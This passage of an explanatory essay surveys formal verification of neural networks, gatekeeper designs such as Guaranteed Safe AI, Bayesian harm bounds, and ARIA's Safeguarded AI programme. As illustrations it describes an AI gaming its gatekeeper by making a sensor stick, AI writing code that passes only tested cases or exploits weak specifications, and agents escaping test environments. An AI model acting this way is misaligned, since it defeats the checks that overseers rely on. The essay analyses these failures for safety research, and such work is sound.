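| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN proved every VGG-16 property in the set. The comparison is uneven, because some of those properties allow only one pixel to change, though others allow all of them to, and the transformer set excludes every problem that a quick method could solve. Still, difficulty depends at least as much on how many inputs may change and by how much, how many units could be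 either on or off, and what operations the network contains. Attention is hard to verify because it multiplies quantities that all depend on the input. To make verification feasible, the transformers in the set were cut to two or three layers and one of their components was simplified, and they label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, which would be a large advance if correct. But the set contains hardly any false properties, so a tool that wrongly answered "proven" would rarely be caught, as the set's creators warn. In other sets, the organisers penalised ACT for ten results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

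ACT is not unusual in this respect. The organisers penalised 94 results from NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, and one from α,β-CROWN, in a set where researchers had deliberately hidden counterexamples. These so-called proofs are usually the answers of complicated programs, which can have bugs. Ladner and colleagues give as a long-term goal requiring the tools to output proofs that other software could check without trusting the tool that found them.

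Most of the image problems test whether a label stays the same when pixels change slightly. Some of the other sets cover more complex properties. In one, a network predicts how to run a power grid, and the problems are about whether its predictions can violate the grid's physical limits by more than a set tolerance. α,β-CROWN settled 68 of those 69 problems. In another, the property is part of a proof that a controller brings a small four-rotor aircraft back to a stable state, and α,β-CROWN settled all 80 problems. In that proof, the aircraft is modeled by a small neural network trained to approximate the equations of flight, so the result applies to a real aircraft only if the approximation is good enough.

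The sentence classifiers are the most relevant to chatbot safety. One detects whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine, and the other concerns medical questions. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which a small network then classifies. The designers generated reworded versions of a sentence, drew the smallest box containing all the resulting lists, and checked whether the network gives every point in the box the right label. The networks did so for 418 boxes but not for the other 662, even though the designers had trained them to resist such changes.

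These results are hard to interpret. A counterexample may be a point in the box that doesn't correspond to any actual sentence, and a new wording of the same question may fall outside the box. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers.

### Certificates from random noise

Another method works for networks of any size because it uses only their outputs. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) turns any image classifier $f$ into a new classifier, $g$. To classify an image, $g$ adds random noise to it many times, runs $f$ on each noisy copy, and returns the most common label. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$.

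Suppose that $f$ gives the top label to a noisy copy with probability at least $p$, where $p$ is more than one half. Then $g$ gives the same label to every image whose distance from the original is less than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

$\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point below which a share $p$ of the standard normal distribution lies. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 1.28 and $R$ is 0.64. Raising $p$ to 0.99 raises $R$ to 1.16.

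The formula comes from the worst case among classifiers that give the top label to a share $p$ of the noisy copies, where this share falls fastest as the image moves. In that case, the classifier has a flat boundary at distance $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from the image, and the image moves straight towards it. After a move of length $d$, the share is $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - d/\sigma)$, which falls to one half exactly when $d = R$. For any other classifier with the same $p$, the share after the same move is at least as large.

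The certificate is nevertheless statistical. Nobody can calculate $p$ exactly for a large network, so people estimate it from a sample of noisy copies. If all 1,000 copies get the same label, we can say with 99.9% confidence only that $p$ is at least $0.001^{1/1000}$, or about 0.993. With $\sigma = 0.5$, that gives a radius of 1.23. If 100,000 copies all agree, the radius is 1.91. At this confidence level, up to one certificate in a thousand may be wrong because the sample was unlucky. Unlike an ordinary test result, the estimate doesn't rely on guessing which images users will send, because the only randomness is in the noise, which the tester generates.

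Cohen and colleagues built a classifier that was certifiably correct for 49% of test images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, under any change of length below 0.5. At the time, no other certified defence was feasible on ImageNet. But such changes are small. If each colour value runs from 0 to 1, altering a single value by half its range reaches the limit. A change of the same length spread evenly over all 150,528 values alters each by about a third of one brightness step.

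The guarantee also applies to $g$, which has to run the original network $f$ many times for each answer, and not to $f$ itself. It ensures only that the label stays the same, not that it is correct. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses the same procedure to find regions where the smoothed classifier certifiably keeps giving the wrong label.

### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

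Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain which calculations a trained network performs internally. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) used such explanations to shorten proofs about very small transformers, with a single attention layer, that find the largest of $K$ numbers. The proofs established a lower bound on accuracy, meaning a guaranteed minimum for the share of inputs that a model answers correctly.

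The obvious proof is to run the model on every input. With 64 possible numbers and four positions, that takes $64^4$ runs, or about 17 million, and each further position multiplies the number of runs by 64. An explanation of how the model works can reduce the computation needed. Suppose the attention layer seems to select the largest number and copy it to the output. A program could then examine the weights and check, for each of the $64^2 = 4{,}096$ ordered pairs of numbers, that the larger one gets more attention. It would check the copying step separately and combine the results into a bound that covers all 17 million inputs.

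Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that more understanding gives shorter proofs. They also found that more faithful explanations give stronger bounds. If an explanation misses something important, the program must assume the worst case for what is missing, which lowers the guaranteed accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends using compact proofs to test explanations that researchers obtained in other ways. That may be a more realistic use than certifying large models.

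The main obstacle to proving such results for larger models is what Gross and colleagues call structureless errors. An explanation usually leaves many small effects unexplained, and a worst-case proof must allow for all of them acting in the harmful direction. For 100 such effects of size 0.01 each, the proof must allow for a total error of 1, although the total would typically be around 0.1 if their directions were random. In a network with many layers, these allowances compound until the bound is useless. Gross and colleagues suggest that guarantees for the typical case might work better, though such a guarantee would no longer be a proof in the usual sense. Even in their toy models, they could not do much to shorten the part of the proof that deals with copying.

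*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reaches much larger models with a different method. It estimates how far a model's output can move when the numbers representing its input text change slightly. For the largest model it covers, GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, it uses these estimates to certify that the predicted next token (a word or part of a word) will stay the same. With a safety factor of 1.5 on the estimates, tests found some false certificates. Doubling the estimates instead left no false certificates in 450 checks, but for changes of up to 0.002 it cut the share of certified cases from 54% to 40%. Choosing a safety factor because it passed 450 checks provides good evidence, but not a proof.

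### Rounding errors

Many verification methods treat a network as a function on real numbers, whereas computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each step. The difference is usually tiny, but it can make a property proven for real numbers fail on the computer. Suppose one unit adds 100,000,000 to its input and the next subtracts 100,000,000. On real numbers, an input of 1 provably gives an output of 1. In the common 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers of that size are 8 apart, so the computer rounds 100,000,001 to 100,000,000 and the output is 0.

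No one except perhaps an attacker would build this network on purpose, but Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed that the problem also affects ordinary trained networks. They searched near the edge of what a verifier had declared safe and found images for which rounding made the declaration false.

The competition has the same difficulty. In earlier years the organisers accepted counterexamples that violated a property only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both answers could count as correct. In 2026, a counterexample could overrule another tool's proof only if it violated the property without any tolerance on a fixed version of the software that runs the network. This makes the results reproducible, but Ladner and colleagues point out that borderline cases still depend on the details of that software. Some tools account for rounding, including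 PyRAT, which came third, when it runs on ordinary processors.

Developers often shrink a finished model by storing its weights with fewer digits, a step called quantisation. The smaller model is a different function, so a proof about the original doesn't cover it unless someone bounds the difference between the two models' outputs. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* sets out to do this.

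### Small changes, and the meaning of "harmless"

A more basic limitation is that most of these proofs concern tiny changes to particular inputs. One set of 100 problems in the competition tests whether an indoor robot's camera still recognises an object after the camera moves by distances on the scale of a hundredth of a millimetre. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of them, but a robot that drives around needs proofs that cover much larger movements.

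Larger changes are harder to tolerate, even for networks trained with verification in mind. In tests that Ladner and colleagues describe, one such network labelled 83.5% of small test images correctly. For 66% of the images, a verifier could prove that the label was correct and would stay correct if each colour value changed by up to 2 of its 255 steps. Another network of the same design, trained to withstand changes of up to 8 steps, labelled 57.2% of the images correctly, and its labels were provably correct for 35.5% under those larger changes.

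For language models, it is unclear what counts as a small change. Adding "not" to an instruction changes one word and reverses the meaning, while a complete paraphrase may preserve it. The GPT-2 result instead covers small changes to the numbers that represent the words. But a small enough region around one word's numbers contains no other word's numbers, so such a certificate may not cover even one change of wording.

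Trying every possible text is as infeasible as trying every possible image, since GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens gives about $10^{94}$ sequences of 20 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) concludes that practical verification needs sets of inputs with a regular structure, such as all texts that fit a given pattern. Attackers can still use texts outside the verified set.

Even with unlimited computing power, someone would first have to define what to prove. For ACAS Xu, engineers could use distance and direction to define when "clear of conflict" would be wrong. Nobody has a comparable definition of a harmless answer from a language model. The same list of chemicals might help a teacher or a poisoner, depending on the conversation.

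### How far the proofs are from frontier models

The largest network with strict proofs in the 2026 results is VGG-16, with 138 million parameters. The small vision transformers in the table above, which are closer in design to a language model, have at most 76,000. Many developers no longer publish the size of their best models, but OpenAI reported that GPT-3, its language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters. That is more than 1,200 times the number in VGG-16 and over two million times the number in those small transformers.

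Part of this gap is an engineering problem. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* explains that standard tools have to hold all of a network's weights, and the matrices for its bounds, in the memory of one GPU. Sergei Vorobyov and Eugene Ilyushin adapted techniques that companies already use to spread the training of large models over many GPUs, which should allow tools to handle larger networks. This doesn't make the bounds tighter, though, and on a deep network a loose bound can leave a tool with far too many cases to split.

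## Proofs about the software and machinery around a network

A developer who can't prove anything about a large network may still be able to prove something about the software or machinery between the network and the world. The delivery robot's brake rule worked this way, as did the filter that Melo and colleagues describe, which replaces any output that a judge function rejects. Several researchers want to do the same for AI systems much more capable than any current robot, letting through only actions that a person or machine has shown to be safe.

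### How a gatekeeper works

Suppose a neural network controls the pump in a storm-water tank (the numbers are again invented). The tank holds 100 m³ and now contains 80. Depending on the weather, between 0 and 12 m³ of water flows in per hour, and the pump can remove up to 15. To save electricity, the network proposes to pump out only 5 m³ an hour for the next two hours. A short program, the gatekeeper, works out the highest level the water could reach:

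$$80 + 2 \times (12 - 5) = 94\ \text{m}^3.$$

The tank can't overflow, so the gatekeeper passes the plan to the pump. If the network had proposed the same rate for three hours, the worst case would have been 101 m³. The gatekeeper would have rejected that plan and run the pump at full power instead, which lowers the water level even in the heaviest rain.

Even if the network is huge, badly trained or hostile, the tank won't overflow as long as the inflow stays within its limits, the gauge, pump and gatekeeper work, and the network has no other way to reach the pump. The model has to include every inflow that can occur, but it doesn't have to predict the rain. In dry weather, though, the gatekeeper rejects some plans that would have been safe.

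For many policies, better engineering cannot remove this disadvantage. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) considers language models that can produce any finite text. It proves that a program can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide whether an output violates the policy. Where no such algorithm exists, a program that blocks every forbidden output must also block some permitted ones.

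### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues call this family of designs Guaranteed Safe AI. Each design has a world model (here, the tank's arithmetic and the limits on inflow), a specification (the water never rises above 100 m³), and a verifier, which produces evidence that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The AI can remain a black box. The verifier can run once before deployment or check each output as it appears.

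For each component, they rank the options by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | No explicit model | 3: cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited | No model needed, because the specification covers all possible worlds |
| Specification (0–7) | None | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | Everything people might want, in every context |
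| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | 4: software that automatically searches for inputs that cause failures | A sound bound or proof that people can read and check |

By their account, a strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. At level 8, testers know how much of the input space they have not yet covered, and at level 9 they have a sound upper bound on the probability of failure. The scales don't measure feasibility, and a high score on one component can't make up for a low score on another. For example, if the specification is a rule in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets (level 2), even a perfect proof would establish only that the system's actions are acceptable under that AI's interpretation of the rule.

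Engineers can write the world model by hand for something like an aircraft's controls. For more complicated surroundings, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write the model as a program that people then inspect, or that networks could learn a probability distribution over theories from data. They propose to handle human behaviour like the rain above. The model includes a set of things people might do, and the verifier checks the specification for each of them. Someone still has to choose that set, and if it includes pedestrians who jump in front of cars at the last moment, the verifier will never allow a self-driving car to move.

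They also answer the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that an AI can threaten humanity only if it can reliably make and carry out complicated plans, and that if this is possible, so are sufficiently accurate world models. But this shows only that a dangerous AI would have to predict some things well, and its knowledge might be in a form that nobody can inspect. A verifier also has to rule out every harmful outcome, whereas an attacker needs only one plan that works.

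A better argument in their favour is that a model of the surroundings can be much simpler than the system that acts in them. The rules of chess fit on a page, but nobody has written down everything a strong chess program has learned. The work may also be reusable, since a gatekeeper built for one network can often serve for the next, whereas a developer has to repeat safety tests for each new network.

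### How errors in the world model add up

The delivery robot's guarantee fell to about 37% after a million steps. This figure comes from the formula $(1-\epsilon)^n$, for a world model that is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each of $n$ steps. When $\epsilon$ is small, the formula is close to $e^{-n\epsilon}$, so the guarantee depends on the product $n\epsilon$. For the robot this product was 1, and $e^{-1}$ is about 0.37. A 99% guarantee requires a product of about 0.01, which over a million steps means an error probability of at most about one in 100 million per step. If $\epsilon$ stays at one in a million, the 99% guarantee lasts for about 10,000 steps, or about 17 minutes for a robot that takes ten steps a second.

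One response is to run the system for a limited time and have it shut down or switch to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. But a hundred periods of 10,000 steps, each with a 99% guarantee, again give about 37% overall. Repeating the verification helps only if people or software use the new observations to find and correct errors in the model. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore also recommend a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches control to a backup system when the two differ. A car can't switch off its steering on a motorway, so the backup must be able to bring it to a safe stop. The backup also needs a proof that relies on weaker assumptions.

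The value of $\epsilon$ may also depend on the network. Suppose the tank's gauge sticks when the pump switches on and off quickly. Normally this almost never happens. But a network rewarded for saving electricity might learn to switch the pump quickly, because a gauge stuck at a low level leads the gatekeeper to approve less pumping. A more capable network is more likely to find such a trick. The error rate engineers measured with the old network may therefore be far too low for the new one, even though the tank, pump and gatekeeper are the same.

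### A bound on harm when nobody knows the right model

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) start from a list of theories about the world, one of which is true, rather than a single world model. They give each theory a prior probability. As data $D$ come in, Bayes' rule shifts probability towards the theories that predicted the data well. Each theory $\tau$ also assigns a probability $h_\tau$ that a proposed action will cause harm. They aim to find an upper limit on $h_{\tau^*}$, the probability of harm under the true theory $\tau^*$, without knowing which theory is true.

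If the observations are independent and all come from the same distribution, the true theory eventually becomes the most probable one. Let $\tilde\tau$ be the theory for which $P(\tau \mid D)\,h_\tau$ is largest. Then, by definition,

$$P(\tau^* \mid D)\,h_{\tau^*} \le P(\tilde\tau \mid D)\,h_{\tilde\tau}.$$

Once $\tau^*$ is the most probable theory, $P(\tau^* \mid D)$ is at least as large as $P(\tilde\tau \mid D)$. The inequality can then hold only if $h_{\tau^*} \le h_{\tilde\tau}$, which is the desired upper limit. The theorem doesn't specify how much data is needed before $\tau^*$ becomes the most probable theory.

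An AI that acts in the world affects what it observes, so its observations are not independent. For this case, Bengio and Cohen's group prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true theory's probability never falls below $\delta$ times its prior. A guardrail can therefore rank the theories by probability and keep each one that has at least a share $\alpha$ of the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. If $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta$ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true theory never leaves the set. While it is there, the highest harm estimate in the set is an upper limit on the true theory's estimate.

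Suppose three theories have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and the chance of harm from an action is 1%, 5% and 80% under them, respectively. The probability-weighted average is about 2%. The rule for independent data selects the first theory and gives a limit of 1%, which is valid only if there are already enough data. With $\alpha = 0.005$, all three theories stay in the set and the limit is 80%, so the guardrail would presumably block the action.

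They tested such guardrails in a simulated game with ten possible actions per turn. Actions earn rewards, but if a reward exceeds a threshold, a bomb explodes and the game ends. There are 1,024 theories about the rewards, all equally likely at the start. For a guarantee that holds with 95% probability, $\alpha$ must be less than $0.05/1024$, or about one in 20,000. With $\alpha$ this small, a theory with almost no support can block an action.

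With $\alpha$ near zero, the guardrail rejected nearly all actions, so there were few explosions and little reward. With $\alpha$ near one, it rejected few actions and the bomb often went off. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a simple guardrail that uses the average harm estimate. In this game, settings strict enough for the theorem left the AI able to do very little. Small risks also add up over many turns. If a guardrail allows an action with a 10% chance of an explosion on each of 25 turns, the bomb goes off about 93% of the time.

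The guarantee also requires that the true theory be on the list and that a computer be able to calculate the probabilities. That calculation is infeasible for any rich set of theories, so the group hopes to train neural networks to approximate the probabilities. It acknowledges that an agent might then learn to exploit loopholes in the approximation.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) take up part of that worry in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They analyse Scientist AI, a design that *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) had suggested as a guardrail for other AI systems. The design would train a network only to estimate how likely statements are to be true, and would never reward it for what happens when people act on its answers. Their theorem states that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor.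 To cause serious harm, a predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that few possible predictors do this, and that nothing in the training favours those that do.

The theorem assumes, however, that dangerous predictors are rare, which the paper supports with informal arguments. It does not cover deliberate misuse or honest mistakes due to a lack of data or computing power. It measures harm by what the training data support, which may differ from what is true. Nobody has yet fully specified the design the theorem describes, and the paper gives no algorithm for preparing the training data. Such an algorithm would have to separate "someone claimed this" from "this is so" across a vast body of text.

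### Proof-carrying code and hardware

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) presents the most ambitious version of the idea, a proposal to extend proofs to computer chips, laboratories, drones and power grids so that even a malicious artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI at least as capable as people at most intellectual work, could do no serious harm.

The starting point is proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in 1998. A program comes with a proof that it meets a specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. This works even if a hostile AI wrote both, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, but the time to check one grows only in proportion to its length. A complete checker for the proof language Metamath takes about 300 lines of Python,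 short enough for people to read and verify themselves.

Tegmark and Omohundro also propose hardware that physically cannot run code without a valid proof, and "provable contracts", which are rules that a device checks before it acts. In their example, terrorists want to use AI to create and spread a deadly virus. The design software would not release a design without a proof that the design is safe for humans, the DNA synthesiser would not run without a proof of safety, and the drones meant to spread the virus would not take off.

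Tegmark and Omohundro expect most of these verified programs to be ordinary code rather than neural networks. A network would discover a useful algorithm, and people or other AI systems would then convert it into code that a verifier can check, as in the toy example of the network that adds numbers. They concede that an AI might already have to be an AGI to explain all its own knowledge this way, and that by then it could be too late. They therefore also suggest having a separate AI study the network from outside.

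The paper's subtitle calls this "the only path to controllable AGI". The argument begins with Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every mathematical structure satisfying a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. A computer has a finite number of states. According to the paper, it follows that if there is no proof that a computer is safe, there must be a way to make it unsafe, and a sufficiently capable AI may find that way.

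This argument is correct for a complete mathematical description of a computer. But the shortest proof of a true safety property might be too long for anyone to store, so an attacker can't necessarily break a system that lacks a usable proof. The argument also doesn't show that a proof about the description applies to the physical machine. Tegmark and Omohundro mention an attack in which someone hides a tiny capacitor in a chip. A rare instruction gradually charges the capacitor until it opens a back door that isn't in the chip's official design. They want sensors that provably detect all such tampering and then erase the device's secret keys, but they note that this would give attackers an easy way to disable the device.

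In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposes outlawing any AGI that lacks at least quantitative safety bounds, just as companies may not sell a drug without knowing how often it has bad side effects. The comparison seems reasonable, but it supports a weaker standard than proof, since drug companies get those figures from clinical trials.

### Can anyone write the world model?

Proposals of this kind are the main subject of the essay that pointed out how little of the Perseverance landing the software proof covered. Its central objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules for what happens in the world. It argues that proving an arbitrary piece of DNA harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell,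 and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

Even a perfect model would need data about the initial state of the world. In 2024, Google scientists finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. The essay argues that AI probably won't solve these problems in time. Experts have worked on them for decades, so an AI at the level of a human expert might not solve them quickly either, and waiting for a superhuman one would defeat the purpose. The essay also notes that self-driving car companies have not proven that their cars won't crash, despite strong incentives to do so.

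The commenter replied that proponents had proposed much narrower properties, which is true of part of the literature. Dalrymple and colleagues list computers that nobody can log in to without the correct credentials, synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in permitted places or for a limited time. But the same paper describes an AI that would check, for any given genetic sequence, whether the risk of harmful uses stays below a set limit, and another that would stabilise the climate without damaging ecosystems. Tegmark and Omohundro's design software, which releases only what is provably safe for humans, is at least as ambitious. The essay's criticism therefore applies to real proposals, but most of it does not apply to the narrow ones.

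It also requires more precision than a proof needs. The gatekeeper for the tank didn't simulate the weather, because a limit on the inflow was enough. For a proof to be feasible, someone must find limits that are certain to hold and still allow useful actions. Engineers can often do this for pumps and brakes. For new DNA sequences, the only limits anyone could defend today would probably rule out almost everything.

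Some of the people most worried about AI agree that a proof is too much to ask. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. On the book's website, *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* answers "No" and says such a proof is probably impossible even in principle, because we might be wrong about how the world works.

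Its example is the "rowhammer" attack on computer memory. In the circuit diagram, a program can change a memory cell only by writing to it. In real chips, rapidly rewriting the cells on both sides can change the contents of the cell between them. Yudkowsky and Soares say they accept that society should take justified risks, but they object to building superhuman AI because they expect disaster by default. They compare the situation to a car heading for a cliff. Someone can therefore reject the demand for proof and still think that the evidence for safety is far from good enough.

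### What proofs have achieved for ordinary software

The best evidence that proven software can withstand attackers comes from conventional software. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) discusses work for the US defence research agency DARPA on software without exploitable bugs. The work used seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls which parts of memory each program can use. Its designers proved that seL4 does exactly what its specification says. This rules out several common types of bug, such as writing past the end of a block of memory, and means that programs can't read or change each other's data without permission.

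Another building block was CompCert, a compiler that translates C programs into processor instructions. The translation is provably equivalent to the original, so a proof about the C program also holds for the instructions. Ammann's 2026 programme document *Safeguarded AI* reports that verified components withstood long attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

Fisher and her co-authors credit this success to faster processors, more automation, better tools, and the decision to write the code and its proof together. The engineers built the code to be checked, as in the designs of Melo and colleagues. Training doesn't produce neural networks this way, but people can write the surrounding software to be checked.

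The proofs cover only the properties in their specifications. A microkernel can stop an AI agent from reading files it has no permission to read, but if the agent has permission to send e-mail, the microkernel won't stop it from sending fraudulent e-mail. The proofs also assume that the hardware works correctly. A Rowhammer attack could change protected memory even if the code and its proof contain no errors.

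Until recently, the main obstacle to such proofs was the amount of work they took. Tegmark and Omohundro describe the effort that went into seL4 as "gargantuan", and Ammann notes that the effort has scaled poorly with the size of the system.

### When AI writes the proofs

By 2022, an AI system could prove 82.6% of a collection of Metamath theorems without human help, up from 56.5% for another system in 2020. Tegmark and Omohundro took this as a sign that AI would soon write proofs about software much faster than people can. They also explained why splitting a proof into parts should shorten the search for it. If finding a proof of length $n$ involves searching $2^n$ possibilities, finding one of length $2n$ involves $2^{2n}$, but finding its two halves separately involves only $2^n + 2^n$. For $n = 20$, that is about two million possibilities instead of about a trillion.

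Progress since then has gone in this direction. Ammann's reading list includes DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an April 2025 system that learns to break theorems into smaller goals, and a November 2025 *Nature* paper on AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for writing formal proofs of problems at the level of mathematical olympiads. These results are only indirect evidence that AI can verify real software at scale, because they are about mathematics, and a proof about a large program is usually longer and messier.

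AI has also increased the amount of software that needs checking. Ammann cites a test in which the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line toolkit for biologists on its own, a job that would have taken human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. Nobody can carefully read code as fast as AI now writes it. If the code comes with a proof, a small trusted program can check the proof.

A proof checker is also harder to cheat than a set of tests. An AI that gets a reward for passing tests may write code that handles only the tested cases, whereas a proof has to cover every case. But the AI can still exploit a badly written specification. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and the proof is trivial. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same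 numbers as the input.

When proofs become easy to produce, more of the human work moves to the specification and the assumptions. Ammann expects this too, and her programme funds tools that help people write and inspect both, for example by pointing out unusual cases and hidden assumptions. This work may be much harder to automate than writing proofs, since only people can say what they wanted the program to do.

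### Why ARIA changed course

Ammann directs Safeguarded AI, one of the best-funded tests of whether these ideas work in practice, and possibly the largest so far. It has £59 million from ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. David Dalrymple, lead author of the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, designed the programme and ran it at first. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy grids, and so help build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through verified gatekeepers.

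In November 2025, ARIA cancelled its plan to fund a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading AI model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that general-purpose models would soon acquire many of the skills he had wanted the team to develop. ARIA redirected the £18 million to open-source modelling and verification tools that any capable AI could use.

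ARIA later also dropped the next round of funding for physical applications and made cybersecurity the priority. ARIA says on the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, that progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". (Dual-use AI can be used for both good and harm.) This undermines the case for gatekeepers, because a gatekeeper restrains only the AI behind it. Someone who wants to cause harm can download a dangerous model and run it without a gatekeeper.

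The new thesis of May 2026, which Ammann wrote after taking over from Dalrymple, adds a political reason: timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by protecting what a dangerous AI, or a person using one, might attack. A verified program can protect a power station without any AI company's agreement. Security software can also be updated faster than physical infrastructure, and HACMS had already shown that proofs can work for such software.

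Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration in 2025 was a formally verified firewall for connections over the open internet. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control increasingly rely on such connections instead of dedicated wires. A firewall is a good target because its job is fairly easy to specify. It must pass permitted messages and block the rest, whatever the sender intends. But a proof about its code doesn't help if someone sets the wrong rules, and poor configuration contributed to some of the 2026 cases in which AI agents got out of test environments.

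ARIA stopped work on the most ambitious part before anyone had tested it, so the change of course doesn't show that gatekeepers fail. But ARIA, one of the idea's main backers, now puts most of its effort into properties that are narrow enough to specify. Ammann's list of open challenges includes a problem that the Perseverance essay had raised, which is how a buyer or regulator can know that a proof is about the system in front of them. It also includes how far people can rely on AI agents to help with the verification.

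ARIA's call for cybersecurity projects, open until July 2026, had one track for teams that build and verify critical software and another for teams that try to break it. An attack that succeeds despite a valid proof would reveal a false assumption or a gap in the specification, neither of which the proof checker can find.

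## What "orders of magnitude safer" can mean

Even a valid proof leaves some risk. People often describe the size of such risks, or how far they need to fall, in orders of magnitude, meaning factors of ten. In the press article *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, says that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow", which is five to six orders of magnitude.

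A claim that a system is "orders of magnitude safer" is meaningful only if it specifies what is being measured and compared. Suppose a company says its new e-mail assistant is a hundred times safer. It might count any message sent to a wrong address as a failure, or only the leak of a private file. It might count failures per message, per user or per year, and compare the assistant with last year's version, a rival product or a human secretary. The figure might also hold for ordinary office work but not when strangers send the assistant messages designed to trick it.

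The choice of unit alone can change how safe something appears. The International Federation of Airworthiness notes that people state aviation accident rates per flight, per departure or per flight hour. If airlines doubled the average length of their flights and passengers faced the same risk on each flight as before, the risk per flight hour would halve.

A ratio also leaves out the starting level of risk. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, point out that a 5% rise in deaths would matter far more for heart attacks than for shark attacks, which kill very few people. Likewise, a very dangerous system made ten times safer may still be dangerous. They also warn that if every company's baseline is a world that already contains its competitors' next models, each may act recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

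### Four readings that can disagree

"Safer" could mean that the assistant fails less often per task, that an attacker has to work harder to make it fail, that it poses less total risk per year, or that it does less expected harm. Expected harm $H$ is the number of tasks $N$ (the exposure), times the failure rate per task $p$, times the average harm per failure $h$:

$$H = N \times p \times h.$$

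Suppose the old version of an AI assistant mishandles one task in 10,000 and the new version one in 100,000 (all numbers here are invented). The new version is ten times safer per task. But people now give it 100 million tasks a day instead of one million, so daily failures rise from 100 to 1,000. Someone with a single task benefits from the lower rate, though a regulator who has to deal with all the failures now has ten times as many. The improvement may itself have caused the growth in use, since people hand over more work to a system that rarely makes mistakes. To keep failures at 100 a day, the company would have had to cut the rate to one in a million.

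Harm can also grow while failures become rarer. Suppose use had stayed at a million tasks a day, so daily failures fell from 100 to 10. The old assistant could only draft messages, and its average mistake cost $20 to fix. The new one can also make payments, and its average mistake costs $2,000. The expected loss rises from $2,000 to $20,000 a day.

If use grows and the assistant can make payments, the four readings give very different answers.

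| | Old assistant | New assistant | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures per task | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 times better |
| Expert work needed to cause a failure | 1 hour | 10 hours | 10 times better |
| Failures per year | 36,500 | 365,000 | 10 times worse |
| Expected loss per year | $730,000 | $730 million | 1,000 times worse |

The effort needed to cause a failure is hard to convert into any of the other measures. If most attackers give up after two hours, raising the effort from one hour to ten might stop nearly all of them. But if one attacker spends the ten hours and publishes the method, everyone else may need only minutes. Attackers can also have an AI do the work, and ten hours of its work may cost them very little. Testers can measure the effort, but to predict the number of failures they also need to know how many attackers there will be and how persistent they are.

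Expected harm seems the most complete of the four, but it treats a thousand accidents that each kill one person the same as one accident that kills a thousand. According to Koessler and colleagues, many regulators treat these cases differently, setting separate limits on the risk to an individual and the risk of a single event that kills a group of people.

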